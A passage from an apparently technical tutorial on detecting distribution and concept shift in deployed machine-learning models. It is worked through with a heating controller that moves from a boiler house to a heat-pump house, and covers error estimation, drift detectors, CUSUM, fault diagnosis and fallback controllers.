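Seasons cause alarms that are statistically correct but useless. Suppose the training data, from January to March, averaged 4 °C and June averages 16 °C. After allowing for correlation, 30 days of June readings differ from the training data by 5.4 standard errors. The input distribution has changed, but the house needs little or no heating and the controller may be working perfectly. Comparing June with earlier Junes would be fairer, but a controller trained on data from January to March has no June records to compare with.

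### Estimating the harm without outcomes

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right. The difference did not noticeably harm a digit classifier.

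The most direct check is to obtain some outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the old-against-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In many applications, outcomes arrive late or not at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, reports that monitors then use changes in inputs or predictions as a proxy for performance.

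Importance weighting gives a better estimate if the shift is a covariate shift. It reuses the old records, for which the outcomes are known, and weights each one by P_deploy(x)/P_train(x):

estimated error = average of [P_deploy(xᵢ)/P_train(xᵢ)] × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose a temperature model is off by 0.8 °C on cold days and by 0.4 °C on other days. If the share of cold days rises from 10% to 20%, the model's average error rises from 0.44 to 0.48 °C. This change in the inputs is easy to detect with enough data, but it hardly matters. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, estimates of error on new inputs usually assume that P(y | x) stays the same. They also need old records wherever new inputs occur. Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, propose simulating outcomes at the new inputs from a fitted model,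 also assuming covariate shift. They mainly discuss linear regression and classification, but the method can be applied to any predictive model.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data. If a classifier is right on 90% of held-out familiar examples, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below. If 25% of the new examples fall below that level, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. In the paper's tests on images and other data, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

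ATC fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the open-window classifier is after its move to the heat-pump house. If the household keeps its windows closed, the classifier is wrong every cold morning, but ATC would estimate its accuracy at close to 100%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds that agreement between models can also rise while their predictions are consistently wrong.

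Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures in general. Without further assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy in the new setting only if the old data and the new inputs together determine P_deploy(y | x). An estimate designed for covariate shift is therefore wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

The boiler example from the discussion of label shift illustrates this. In training, a fifth of boilers are faulty. A warning pattern appears in 80% of faulty boilers and 5% of healthy ones, so 20% of all boilers have it. The classifier calls a boiler faulty whenever it has the pattern. In the new setting, 6.5% of boilers have the pattern. The following figures are all consistent with that rate.

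| In the new setting | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers with the pattern | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Boilers that are faulty | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| Fault reports that are correct | 80% | 25% |
| Faulty boilers that the classifier misses, as a share of all boilers | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Wrong answers in total | 6.0% | 5.3% |

Data from more unlabelled boilers would make the 6.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which column applies. To find that out, an engineer has to know why the pattern became rarer or inspect some of the boilers.

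### Disagreement between models

Another group of methods tests whether models that fit the old data equally well still agree on the new inputs. Detectron, a test case in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new data. If the second model can disagree significantly more often there than on familiar data, Detectron classifies the shift as harmful.

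*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids training a second model for each check. The classifier's final layer represents a distribution of plausible outputs. For a batch of new inputs, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate of disagreement with the classifier's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is above, say, the 95th percentile for familiar batches, which sets the false alarm rate for unchanged data at about 5%. The guarantees for harmful and harmless shifts require further assumptions about how inputs and labels have changed.

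*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) introduced CALD, a shift test for pretrained models that read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without further training. For each batch of new rows, CALD briefly retrains the model's last layers to classify a set of familiar rows correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If they differ enough, the model can do both and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the error is unusually low compared with the error for familiar batches.

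CALD was tested on 14 datasets with two pretrained models, TabPFN and TabICL. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The table averages the published alarm rates over each group. MSP and relative Mahalanobis are the single-input scores from the previous section, applied here to batches of 128 rows.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
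|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| MSP | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 39% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination of results in this table, but its advantage over simple classifier confidence (MSP) is modest. With TabPFN, CALD misses many more harmful shifts than MSP does. MMD detects nearly every shift, harmful or not. On one census dataset, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but MMD raised an alarm for every batch, while CALD raised none.

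CALD has a formal limit on false alarms, which is about 7% with the 50 calibration batches used in these tests. The limit does not cover the published results, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. They report that CALD detects shifts about as well on average with a fixed learning rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor of this kind can separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If each input has one correct label and the labels do not change, the error rate changes by

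P_deploy(M) − P_train(M)

Only movement into or out of M affects the error rate, but a monitor that uses the inputs or features also responds to movement elsewhere. For example, if the weather warms from 5 to 10 °C and the one-hour rule works at both temperatures, the inputs shift without changing the error rate.

Nguyen and colleagues exclude concept shift from CALD's scope. No method that relies on disagreement between models helps with the heat pump at six on the first morning, because models trained only on the boiler records all make the same wrong prediction.

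## Detecting new equipment when the inputs look familiar

No test can detect the heat pump from readings that are equally common in both houses, such as those at six on the first morning. A better detector or more data would not help, because the limit follows from the definition of a test.

### Why tests on inputs alone must fail

A test that uses only inputs is a rule that decides, for every possible sequence of n inputs, whether to raise an alarm. Let A be the set of sequences that trigger one. If sequences of inputs have the same distribution in both settings, then for any A

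P_deploy((x₁, …, xₙ) ∈ A) = P_train((x₁, …, xₙ) ∈ A)

The left side is the chance of detecting the change, and the right side is the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects the change 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. P(y | x) appears on neither side, so the size of the concept shift makes no difference. The number of inputs doesn't matter either, because the equation holds for every n.

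The result also applies to a model's confidence, the disagreement within an ensemble and any other score that a fixed model computes from x. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (April 2026) reports that when only P(y | x) changed, none of its proxy measures moved at all in either of the two domains it covered.

In practice, the inputs may also change slightly. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends the argument to this case for models that rank company shares. The total variation distance between two input distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs, so a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the false alarm rate is 5%, no input test can detect the change more than 15% of the time.

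Sanderink also tested scores that predict a model's error on each image. Combined over 10,000 images, they detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the scores could not detect the change, and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. On up to 100 American shares, similar scores barely separated bad trading days from good ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A test that used early returns, from before the forecast period ended, reached 0.796. The trading results come from simulations on historical data.

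The proof requires whole sequences of inputs to have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than it may seem. In a house, the room temperature at 6:15 is both an input for the next prediction and the outcome of the previous one. A test on pairs of consecutive readings therefore uses outcomes, and it can detect the heat pump because the room never warmed by only 0.1 °C in a quarter of an hour at full heat with the boiler.

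*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes another way around the limit. A monitor may be able to track a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes without outcome data if the change happens in small steps that also shift the inputs, even if the inputs end up distributed as they were at the start. This does not work when an installer replaces a boiler in a day, because the change happens all at once.

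An engineer can also add an input, such as a water temperature sensor, which could reveal the heat pump on a cold day before the room had time to respond. *Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025) classifies a new heating system as a change in the inputs, because it may affect only the temperature of the water it supplies. The paper classifies new occupants as concept shift, because its model has no input for occupancy. But the model has no input for water temperature either, only the control signal, so a heat source that gave less heat for the same signal would also be a concept shift for that model.

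### How soon the outcomes arrive

A heating controller that predicts the temperature a quarter of an hour ahead can check its prediction a quarter of an hour later. Medical models often have to wait much longer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months:

| What the model predicts | Usual wait for the outcome |
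|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 24 to 72 hours |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days |
| A diagnosis | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Harm within 30 days of a scan | 7 to 30 days |

The sepsis model made 410,000 predictions during the study. If a new laboratory method made the model unreliable overnight, it could make roughly 8,000 to 10,000 predictions in the two weeks before all the first day's outcomes were known.

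The choice of error measure can delay detection further. In the first six months, the intensive care model's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, so the model still ranked patients almost as well as before. But its calibration slope, which is 1 when high and low risk estimates are spread correctly, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem later.

Kopanitsa found that missing and late input data tended to accompany or precede the loss of calibration. A hospital can measure both immediately. They are useful warnings, but they work only when the cause of the problem also affects the inputs. Four models are too few to establish how often that happens. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* suggests using an input alarm to decide when to pay for expert labels, which then provide the missing outcomes.

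### Residuals in the two houses

The one-hour rule produces no residual until 7:00, but a model that predicts the temperature every 15 minutes produces one at 6:15. With full heat and 0 °C outside, the boiler model predicts that a 17 °C room will warm by 0.83 °C in 15 minutes, but the heat pump warms it by only 0.13 °C. If each reading has a standard error of 0.1 °C, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 0.14 °C. The shortfall of 0.70 °C is five times that standard error, so one 15-minute step is enough to reject the boiler model.

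The residual grows with the heating command u, which runs from 0 for off to 1 for full power. The boiler model overestimates the heat supply by 14u kilowatts, which produces a residual of about 5u standard deviations every 15 minutes.

| Situation in the heat-pump house | Predicted change in 15 minutes | Measured change | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heat, 17 °C indoors, 0 °C outdoors | +0.83 °C | +0.13 °C | 5 |
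| Holding 20 °C when it is 15 °C outdoors | +0.12 °C | 0 | 0.8 |
| Heating off, 17 °C indoors, 0 °C outdoors | −0.17 °C | −0.17 °C | 0 |

With the heating off, the two houses are identical. An owner who moves in May might not need heating until October, and until then the controller's predictions would be as accurate as in the old house. A long record of small residuals is therefore evidence about the heat source only if the heating was on.

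Penuela, Moghimian Hoosh and colleagues (2025) encountered the same limitation in *Indoor thermal comfort management*, where they used a model of a simulated room to detect faults. They point out that a broken window doesn't affect the room temperature if it is equally warm inside and outside. The model was otherwise very sensitive to changes in the room. Changing one of the simulator's parameters by 15% raised the model's average forecast error from 0.16 to 1.35 °C.

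### A short test heating

The controller can run the heating at full power on the day of installation and measure the response, without waiting for cold weather. In the box model, the indoor temperatures with the boiler and the heat pump differ by 0.70 °C after 15 minutes in any weather, because both houses lose heat at the same rate.

A fixed test period would have to be short, since an hour at full power on a 15 °C day would warm the house with the boiler from 20 to 23.7 °C. It is better to stop the test once the room has warmed by 1 °C. The boiler takes 16 minutes to do this and the heat pump takes 61, and each delivers between 5 and 6 kWh of heat. The test leaves the room slightly warm for a few hours and wastes a little energy if the house did not need heating that day.

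The longer test also gives a better estimate of the equipment's output. An error of 0.14 °C in the temperature rise causes an error of 2.8 kW in the estimate after 15 minutes, but 0.7 kW after an hour. The short test can therefore rule out a 20 kW boiler, but an estimate of 6 ± 2.8 kW is of little use for planning. Even with an estimate of 6 ± 0.7 kW, warming a 17 °C room to 20 °C on a freezing morning could take between 5 and 9.5 hours.

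Real houses respond more slowly at first than the box model because the water and radiators have to warm up before the room does, so Penuela and colleagues include the heater's own temperature in their simulation. A 15-minute test in a house with underfloor heating might show almost no change with any heat source. The test also measures output on only one day, and a heat pump tested at 15 °C delivers less heat at −10 °C.

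Turning the equipment on and off is useful beyond the first day. When Penuela and colleagues adapted their model to recorded data from real buildings, it learned best from rooms where the heating and cooling switched most often. If the heating is always on or always off, the model cannot separate its effect from everything else that affects the room. In a simulated greenhouse, they switched the equipment off at ten starting temperatures and timed how long the greenhouse stayed comfortable. After further training on these tests, the model's typical error in predicting that time fell from 36 to 4 minutes for heating. The evaluation apparently used shifted copies of the same tests, so the error for new conditions is probably larger.

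A test at installation can't detect equipment that someone replaces later. For that, the controller has to keep checking its residuals.

### The cumulative sum test

A residual of 0.8 standard deviations is nothing unusual, but twenty in a row with that average are. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up such small deviations. Let z_t be the shortfall at step t, predicted minus measured, divided by its usual standard deviation. Starting from S₀ = 0, the test computes

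S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. If nothing has changed, z_t averages zero and the subtraction of k keeps pulling the sum back down. If z_t averages more than k, the sum climbs. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long period of good predictions does not delay a later alarm. A second sum that uses −z_t detects rooms that warm more than predicted.

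According to *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the usual choice for k is half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly. This follows from the likelihood ratio. If the residuals are normal and their mean rises from 0 to δ standard deviations, each one adds

log [p_new(z) / p_old(z)] = δ(z − δ/2)

to the evidence for a change, so summing z − δ/2 is the same as summing the evidence, apart from the constant factor δ. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the theory. When the readings are independent and both distributions are known, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms.

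The simplest alternative is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. The table compares it with a CUSUM that uses k = 0.5 and h = 7.4, assuming independent normal residuals. Both thresholds are set to give one false alarm in about 10,000 readings, or 104 days.

| Average shortfall | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations (full heat) | 1 reading | 2 readings |
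| 1 standard deviation | About 300 readings, or 3 days | 15 readings, or 4 hours |
| 0.8 standard deviations (mild day) | About 510 readings, or 5 days | 21 readings, or 5 hours |

On a freezing morning, both tests detect the heat pump by half past six, the Shewhart chart slightly sooner. On a mild day, the CUSUM is more than twenty times as fast as the Shewhart chart. A controller could run both.

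Real residuals are not independent. An error in one temperature reading shifts two consecutive residuals in opposite directions, so sensor noise partly cancels in the sum. A sunny afternoon or a house full of guests pushes many residuals in the same direction and can cause a false alarm. The threshold h should therefore be set using real residuals recorded while nothing had changed. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (July 2026) does this for a rainfall model by running the CUSUM on random segments from such a period and adjusting h until the average time to a false alarm reaches the target.

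Some owners may care only about changes in the residuals that make the controller noticeably worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (February 2026) tests whether a model's average loss since the start of monitoring exceeds its normal level. This suits a newly moved controller, whose errors are large from the first day. It detects later changes more slowly, because the earlier good days remain in the average. After 100 days with an error of 0.1 °C, an increase to 0.8 °C would take 17 days to raise the average to 0.2 °C.

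### Error-based drift detectors

The CUSUM requires a baseline of normal residuals. Machine-learning developers often use drift detectors that learn this baseline from the stream of errors. *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption* (Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these detectors on heating and ventilation equipment.

**ADWIN** (adaptive windowing) keeps a growing window of recent errors and tries dividing it into an older and a newer part. It signals drift if the average errors of the two parts differ by at least

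ε_cut = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, δ′ sets the false alarm rate, and m satisfies 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts. The threshold falls as both parts get longer. After an alarm, ADWIN discards the older part.

**DDM** (drift detection method) counts mistakes. For a model that predicts temperatures, Derzsi and colleagues counted an error as a mistake if it was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the average error on the training data. After i predictions, DDM has a mistake rate e_i with standard deviation σ_i, and it signals drift if

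e_i + σ_i ≥ e_min + 3σ_min

where e_min and σ_min are the lowest values so far. Suppose a model makes one prediction a day and has been wrong on 10% of days. If it is then wrong every day, DDM raises an alarm after 7 days if the change came after 100 days, but after 12 days if it came after 300. It becomes slower with age because it averages over the whole period since the last alarm.

**EDDM** (early drift detection method) tracks the mean e′ and standard deviation σ′ of the number of predictions between mistakes. It signals drift if e′ + 2σ′ falls below 90% of its highest value so far. It is designed for gradual changes. It can't raise an alarm until the model has made at least 30 mistakes, which takes about 300 predictions at a mistake rate of 10%.

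**KSWIN** (Kolmogorov–Smirnov windowing) applies the KS test to errors. Derzsi and colleagues used the last 100 daily errors and compared the newest 30 with 30 chosen at random from the rest. With their settings, KSWIN signals drift if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 0.42. If every new error is larger than all the old ones, the gap passes 0.42 by the thirteenth day.

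These detectors look for a change within the stream of errors, which is a serious limitation for a controller that has just moved. If the stream begins on the first day in the heat-pump house, the errors are large from the start and there are no earlier, smaller errors to compare them with. An installer would have to begin the stream with errors from the old house. The CUSUM avoids this problem because its standard for normal residuals already comes from the old house.

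Some changes leave the size of the errors the same. If a model once predicted 0.3 °C too high and now predicts 0.3 °C too low, its absolute error has not changed, although the CUSUM on signed residuals would detect the change. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) includes an artificial example in which the data move without changing a classifier's error rate, so ADWIN and DDM would not detect the change. A classifier trained on the new data could do better, but nobody would know to train one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) concludes that error-based detectors are generally unsuitable for monitoring a system, as opposed to a model.

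In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed an extreme case for conformal test martingales, the betting tests from the previous section. He gave the test the exact distribution of outcomes for each input, then moved the average input from 0 to 20 and the average outcome from 0 to 10. The test did not detect the change, although the old and new data formed two completely separate clusters. When he instead moved both averages only to 2, the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵.

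In the undetected case, P(y | x) did not change, so the predictions remained just as accurate. If the aim was to protect the predictions, raising no alarm was arguably correct. An engineer who also wants to detect changes in the inputs can run a separate test on them.

### Retraining after alarms in 14 German buildings

Derzsi and colleagues tested the four detectors on two years of measurements from 14 non-residential buildings in Aachen, half of them schools. The buildings had 17 air-handling units, 12 boilers and 6 heat exchangers. For each of these 35 devices, they trained three models on the first year: a random forest, a standard neural network and a neural network with tuned settings. Throughout the second year, the models predicted temperatures or valve positions for the next 24 hours.

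Each model ran once without updates and once with each detector, which gave 525 simulations. After an alarm, the researchers trained a new model from scratch on the data since the previous alarm, using at least 28 days of data. The table shows how much retraining changed the prediction error compared with never updating the model. Each range covers the three model types, and positive numbers are improvements.

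| Detector | Air-handling units | Boilers | Heat exchangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | +14% to +26% | −27% to +6% | +28% to +35% |
| DDM | −11% to +12% | −23% to +8% | +27% to +35% |
| EDDM | −75% to −55% | −37% to −3% | +16% to +36% |
| KSWIN | +7% to +10% | −31% to −4% | +9% to +31% |

Retraining improved the heat-exchanger models in every combination, by 9.4% to 35.6%, though there were only six heat exchangers. It made the boiler models worse in 10 of 12 combinations. Retraining with EDDM made the air-handling unit models 55% to 75% worse. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 6.44% to 35.58%, which leaves out every combination in which retraining made the models worse.

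The boiler models were the most accurate to begin with, so they had the least to gain from retraining. Retraining could also make them worse, because the original models had a full year of data and a replacement could have as little as four weeks. A model trained only on data from April, for example, has no examples from January. Derzsi and colleagues similarly suggest that retraining is counterproductive when the original model already captures the essential patterns.

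Devices usually went through 8 to 14 models in the year. KSWIN often reached 14, or about one every four weeks, which was apparently as often as the 28-day minimum allowed. Boilers are not replaced every month, so most of these alarms must have had other causes, and the changing seasons are the obvious candidate. The researchers had no list of real equipment changes, so they could not tell how many alarms were correct.

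They conclude that the timing of retraining matters more than its frequency, because the number of models was not clearly related to accuracy except for air-handling units. This is plausible, but they did not compare the detectors with retraining on a fixed schedule. In an earlier study of electricity demand that they cite, retraining every 24 hours gave the best results overall, and KSWIN came close with less than half as many retrainings.

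The results show that an alarm is not proof of new equipment. It shows at most that the errors have changed, and it is worth finding out why before discarding the model.

### New equipment or a fault

A heat pump, an open window, a worn part and a faulty sensor can all make a room seem to warm too slowly. They call for different responses, since a window only needs closing but a model that assumes the wrong heat source will mispredict all winter. The residuals often differ between periods with the heating on and off. The table gives these residuals as the measured minus the predicted temperature change over 15 minutes, with 17 °C on the thermostat and 0 °C outdoors.

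| Cause | Full heat | Heating off | Development over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kW heat pump | −0.70 °C | 0 | Starts at installation and lasts |
| Boiler worn down to 18 kW | −0.10 °C | 0 | Grows slowly |
| Open windows that raise the heat loss fivefold | −0.70 °C | −0.68 °C | Ends when someone closes them |
| Sensor stuck at one value | −0.83 °C | +0.17 °C | The reading never changes |
| Sensor that reads 2 °C too high | +0.02 °C | +0.02 °C | One jump of 2 °C when the fault begins |

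At full heat, the open windows produce the same residual as the heat pump. The controller can tell them apart by switching the heating off for 15 minutes, because only the room with open windows then cools faster than predicted. A constant sensor error causes one jump and is then nearly undetectable, because it cancels when the model compares two readings. If the sensor was already wrong on the first day, there is no jump, and a second thermometer is the easiest way to find the error.

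With more data, an engineer can convert the residuals into missing heat and fit the formula

C × (predicted change − measured change) / Δt = a u + b (T − T_out) + c

The coefficient a measures a loss of heating power, b measures extra heat loss through the walls or windows, and c covers constant effects such as heat from people. For the heat pump, a is 14 kW and b is zero, while for the open windows, a is zero and b is about 0.8 kW/K. The fit works only if the heating command and the temperature difference vary independently. If the heating runs at full power only on cold mornings, a and b are hard to separate.

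A boiler whose output suddenly drops to 6 kW produces the same residuals as a 6 kW heat pump. The controller cannot tell them apart from the room temperature alone, so it needs other information, such as a gas meter reading, the water temperature or an answer from the householder. It can make the next prediction without this information, because the house has 6 kW of heat either way, but it needs the information to decide whether to call a technician.

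Penuela and colleagues' simulated tests show how quickly residuals can reveal a fault. Their detector raised an alarm when the error of forecasts ten minutes ahead passed a threshold. They tested it on 500 faulty and 500 normal cases for each of five faults. It detected at least 99% of the faulty cases, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. Detection took an average of about 7 minutes for failed cooling and 14 minutes for failed heating. But they tested each fault separately against normal operation, so the detector did not have to identify the cause. If a heat pump had replaced a boiler, the detector would probably have reported a heating failure.

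The speed of a change can also help distinguish new equipment from wear. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a monitor for ship motors that estimates the slow drift in each sensor's residuals, subtracts it, and runs a CUSUM on the remainder. It uses the highest result from any sensor because an average could hide a hot spot near one of them. Subtracting the drift prevents ageing from causing alarms, but the monitor can also miss a fault that develops slowly enough. In a house, the subtraction would hide the worn boiler, while the heat pump would appear as a sudden fault.

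A developer could instead train a classifier on examples of known faults, but that classifier can also fail in a new setting. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, warn that a fault detector may classify an unfamiliar fault, or a familiar one in a different environment, as normal. They leave one type of fault out of training at a time and select the models that still detect it. In tests on a power network, a chiller and an air-handling unit, this method substantially improved the detection of unfamiliar faults.

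They also train several models and send a technician the cases that the models classify as normal but disagree about most. The same approach might identify some unfamiliar heating equipment, but it would miss the heat pump if every model classified it as a weak boiler. Asking the new owner what heats the house is cheaper and more reliable.

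## What a system should do when it leaves its validated conditions

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a sensible response, which is hard to arrange when most alarms are false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs but also wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. A heating controller that makes a decision every 15 minutes would raise about five false alarms a day and a correct one about every 11 days.

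The same detector is far more useful just after a move. If the new house has a 50% chance of having different equipment, and the detector responds to that difference with the same error rates, 95% of its alarms are correct. An installer could therefore choose a sensitive setting for the first few days and a less sensitive one later.

### When to switch and when to switch back

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the learned controller will fail on the current input, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of using a fallback controller when the learned one would have worked. If the fallback prevents the loss, switching has the lower expected cost when

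(1 − p) c < pL, or p > c / (c + L)

Suppose an unnecessary night of constant heating costs 20p, and the household would pay £2 to avoid a cold morning. The controller should then switch to constant heating if the chance of failure is above 9%. Even if every novel input caused a failure, the chance of failure after an alarm from the detector above would be only 2%, so the controller should ignore the alarm. If a failure could freeze a pipe and cause £500 of damage, the threshold would be 0.04%, and the controller should respond to every alarm even though 98% of them are false. For this detector, responding to every alarm is worthwhile once a failure costs about 53 times as much as an unnecessary switch.

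In practice, the probability of failure, p, is hard to estimate because a novel input does not always cause a failure. A developer needs records of failures to turn novelty scores into estimates of p.

A controller can also wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, three in a row occur about once every 88 days. After a lasting change, the detector still produces three in a row within 50 minutes on average. But false alarms tend to cluster, because consecutive readings are similar. If the overall rate is still 5% but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a run of three occurs about every 39 hours. The rule also misses any novelty that lasts for only one or two readings.

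Separate thresholds for entering and leaving fallback prevent rapid switching. Suppose the specification's lower limit is −15 °C, the air stays at that temperature all day, and the sensor has a random error of about 0.3 °C. With a single threshold at −15 °C, half the readings fall on each side, and the controller switches about 48 times a day. If it enters fallback below −15 °C and leaves only above −13 °C, it switches once.

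Setting a lower residual threshold for leaving the fallback is not enough if the fallback hides the problem. In the heat-pump house, a fallback that heats gently in mild weather would keep the boiler model's residuals small even though the model is still wrong for that house. If the controller then returned to the one-hour rule, it would fail on the next freezing morning. Before switching back, it should pass a test under the conditions that caused the alarm, such as a short spell at full power.

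### Warning, restricting, handing over and retraining

The table shows what four responses would achieve in the heat-pump house when it is 0 °C outside and the room has cooled to 17 °C by 6 a.m. on the first morning.

| Response | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | The room is still at 17.5 °C at seven | Someone has to read the warning and know what to do |
| Stop the room cooling below 19.1 °C at night | No help on the first morning, but later ones are within 0.5 °C of the target | The right limit depends on the weather and the new equipment |
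| Hand over to a thermostat that holds 20 °C | The room is warm by about 12:35, and at seven on later mornings | It uses about 3 kWh more heat a night than a well-timed setback |
| Retrain the model | None until there are enough new data | Something else has to run the heating in the meantime |

These responses work best together. A controller could switch to a fallback at once, prompt the owner to enter what heats the house, and retrain while the fallback runs. Retraining alone is risky because a model fitted to a few weeks of data can be worse than the one it replaces.

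A change that invalidates the learned controller may also invalidate its fallback, so the fallback needs its own validity domain. An installer might trust a timer that starts the heating two hours early, because it always worked with the boiler, but in the heat-pump house it would leave the room at 18.0 °C. A thermostat that holds 20 °C around the clock is a better choice, but below −10 °C the heat pump can't supply enough heat to maintain that temperature.

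### Switching and retraining in a simulated building

Stoffel, Henkel and colleagues (2023) combined a handover with retraining in *Safe operation of online learning data driven model predictive control*. Their model predictive controller uses neural networks to predict how a building will respond. It measures the distance to the nearest training records, and a robust fallback controller takes over when the distance shows that the networks are extrapolating. The networks keep retraining during operation, which gradually enlarges their validity domain.

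The approach was tested on a simulated building energy system from BOPTEST, a framework for comparing building controllers. One set of training data came from a period when the system's operation was deliberately varied a great deal, and the other from ordinary operation at a fixed temperature. Networks trained on the ordinary data tended to extrapolate as soon as the controller did anything else. Safe operation combined with online learning significantly improved performance.

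Most owners have only ordinary data, so the second case is more realistic. It also shows that learning during fallback can be difficult, because a fallback that holds a fixed temperature mainly produces more of the data the networks already have. The validity domain grows only if the system also visits new states, so either the fallback has to vary its behaviour or the detector has to allow small steps beyond the existing data.

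New equipment causes a further problem because it makes the old records wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a model trains on 90 boiler mornings and 10 heat-pump mornings, all with the room at 17 °C and 0 °C outside. Its least-squares prediction for the room after an hour of heating is the average, 19.75 °C, but with the heat pump the room reaches only 17.5 °C. The old data are worth keeping when the controller is extrapolating, but after a change of heat source it should discard the records that involve heating or give them little weight. The controller cannot distinguish these two cases by measuring distance to the training inputs.

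### Keeping a fallback within reach

At six on the first morning, no controller can warm the room by seven, so even a perfect alarm would come too late. The mistake was letting the room cool to 17 °C. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that avoids such situations by keeping a safe fallback available at every step.

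The method is designed for machines that steer by camera. A neural network estimates the machine's position from images, while simpler sensors, such as a speed sensor, keep working if the network fails. A delivery drone that loses its position estimate can land, but landing is dangerous if the drone is above a busy road.

At each step the controller computes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the task using the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only the simpler sensors and must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the machine safe without the network. For the drone, this could be every landed position away from the road. The plans have to satisfy three conditions:

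- R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T
- R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R
- u_nominal(t) = u_fallback(t)

R_k contains every state the machine could be in after k steps of the fallback plan, given bounded disturbances and the network's normal errors. X is the set of permitted states and X_R is the recovery set. The last condition requires both plans to begin with the same action, so the controller can take that action without giving up the fallback. If an alarm comes at the next step, the controller carries out the rest of the fallback plan already computed.

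In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down and crossed only when it had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and had to crash-land on the road.

The monitor that raises the alarm can use any novelty score, but the developer has to calibrate it on test runs in the new conditions. From each run in which the network fails, the method uses only the first moment when the error exceeds a set tolerance. This gives one data point per run, so the correlation between readings within a run does no harm. If n runs contain a failure and the developer chooses a risk level δ, the chance of missing a failure is at most

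δ + 1 / (n + 1)

With fewer than 20 failures to learn from, the monitor can guarantee a limit of 5% only by always raising the alarm.

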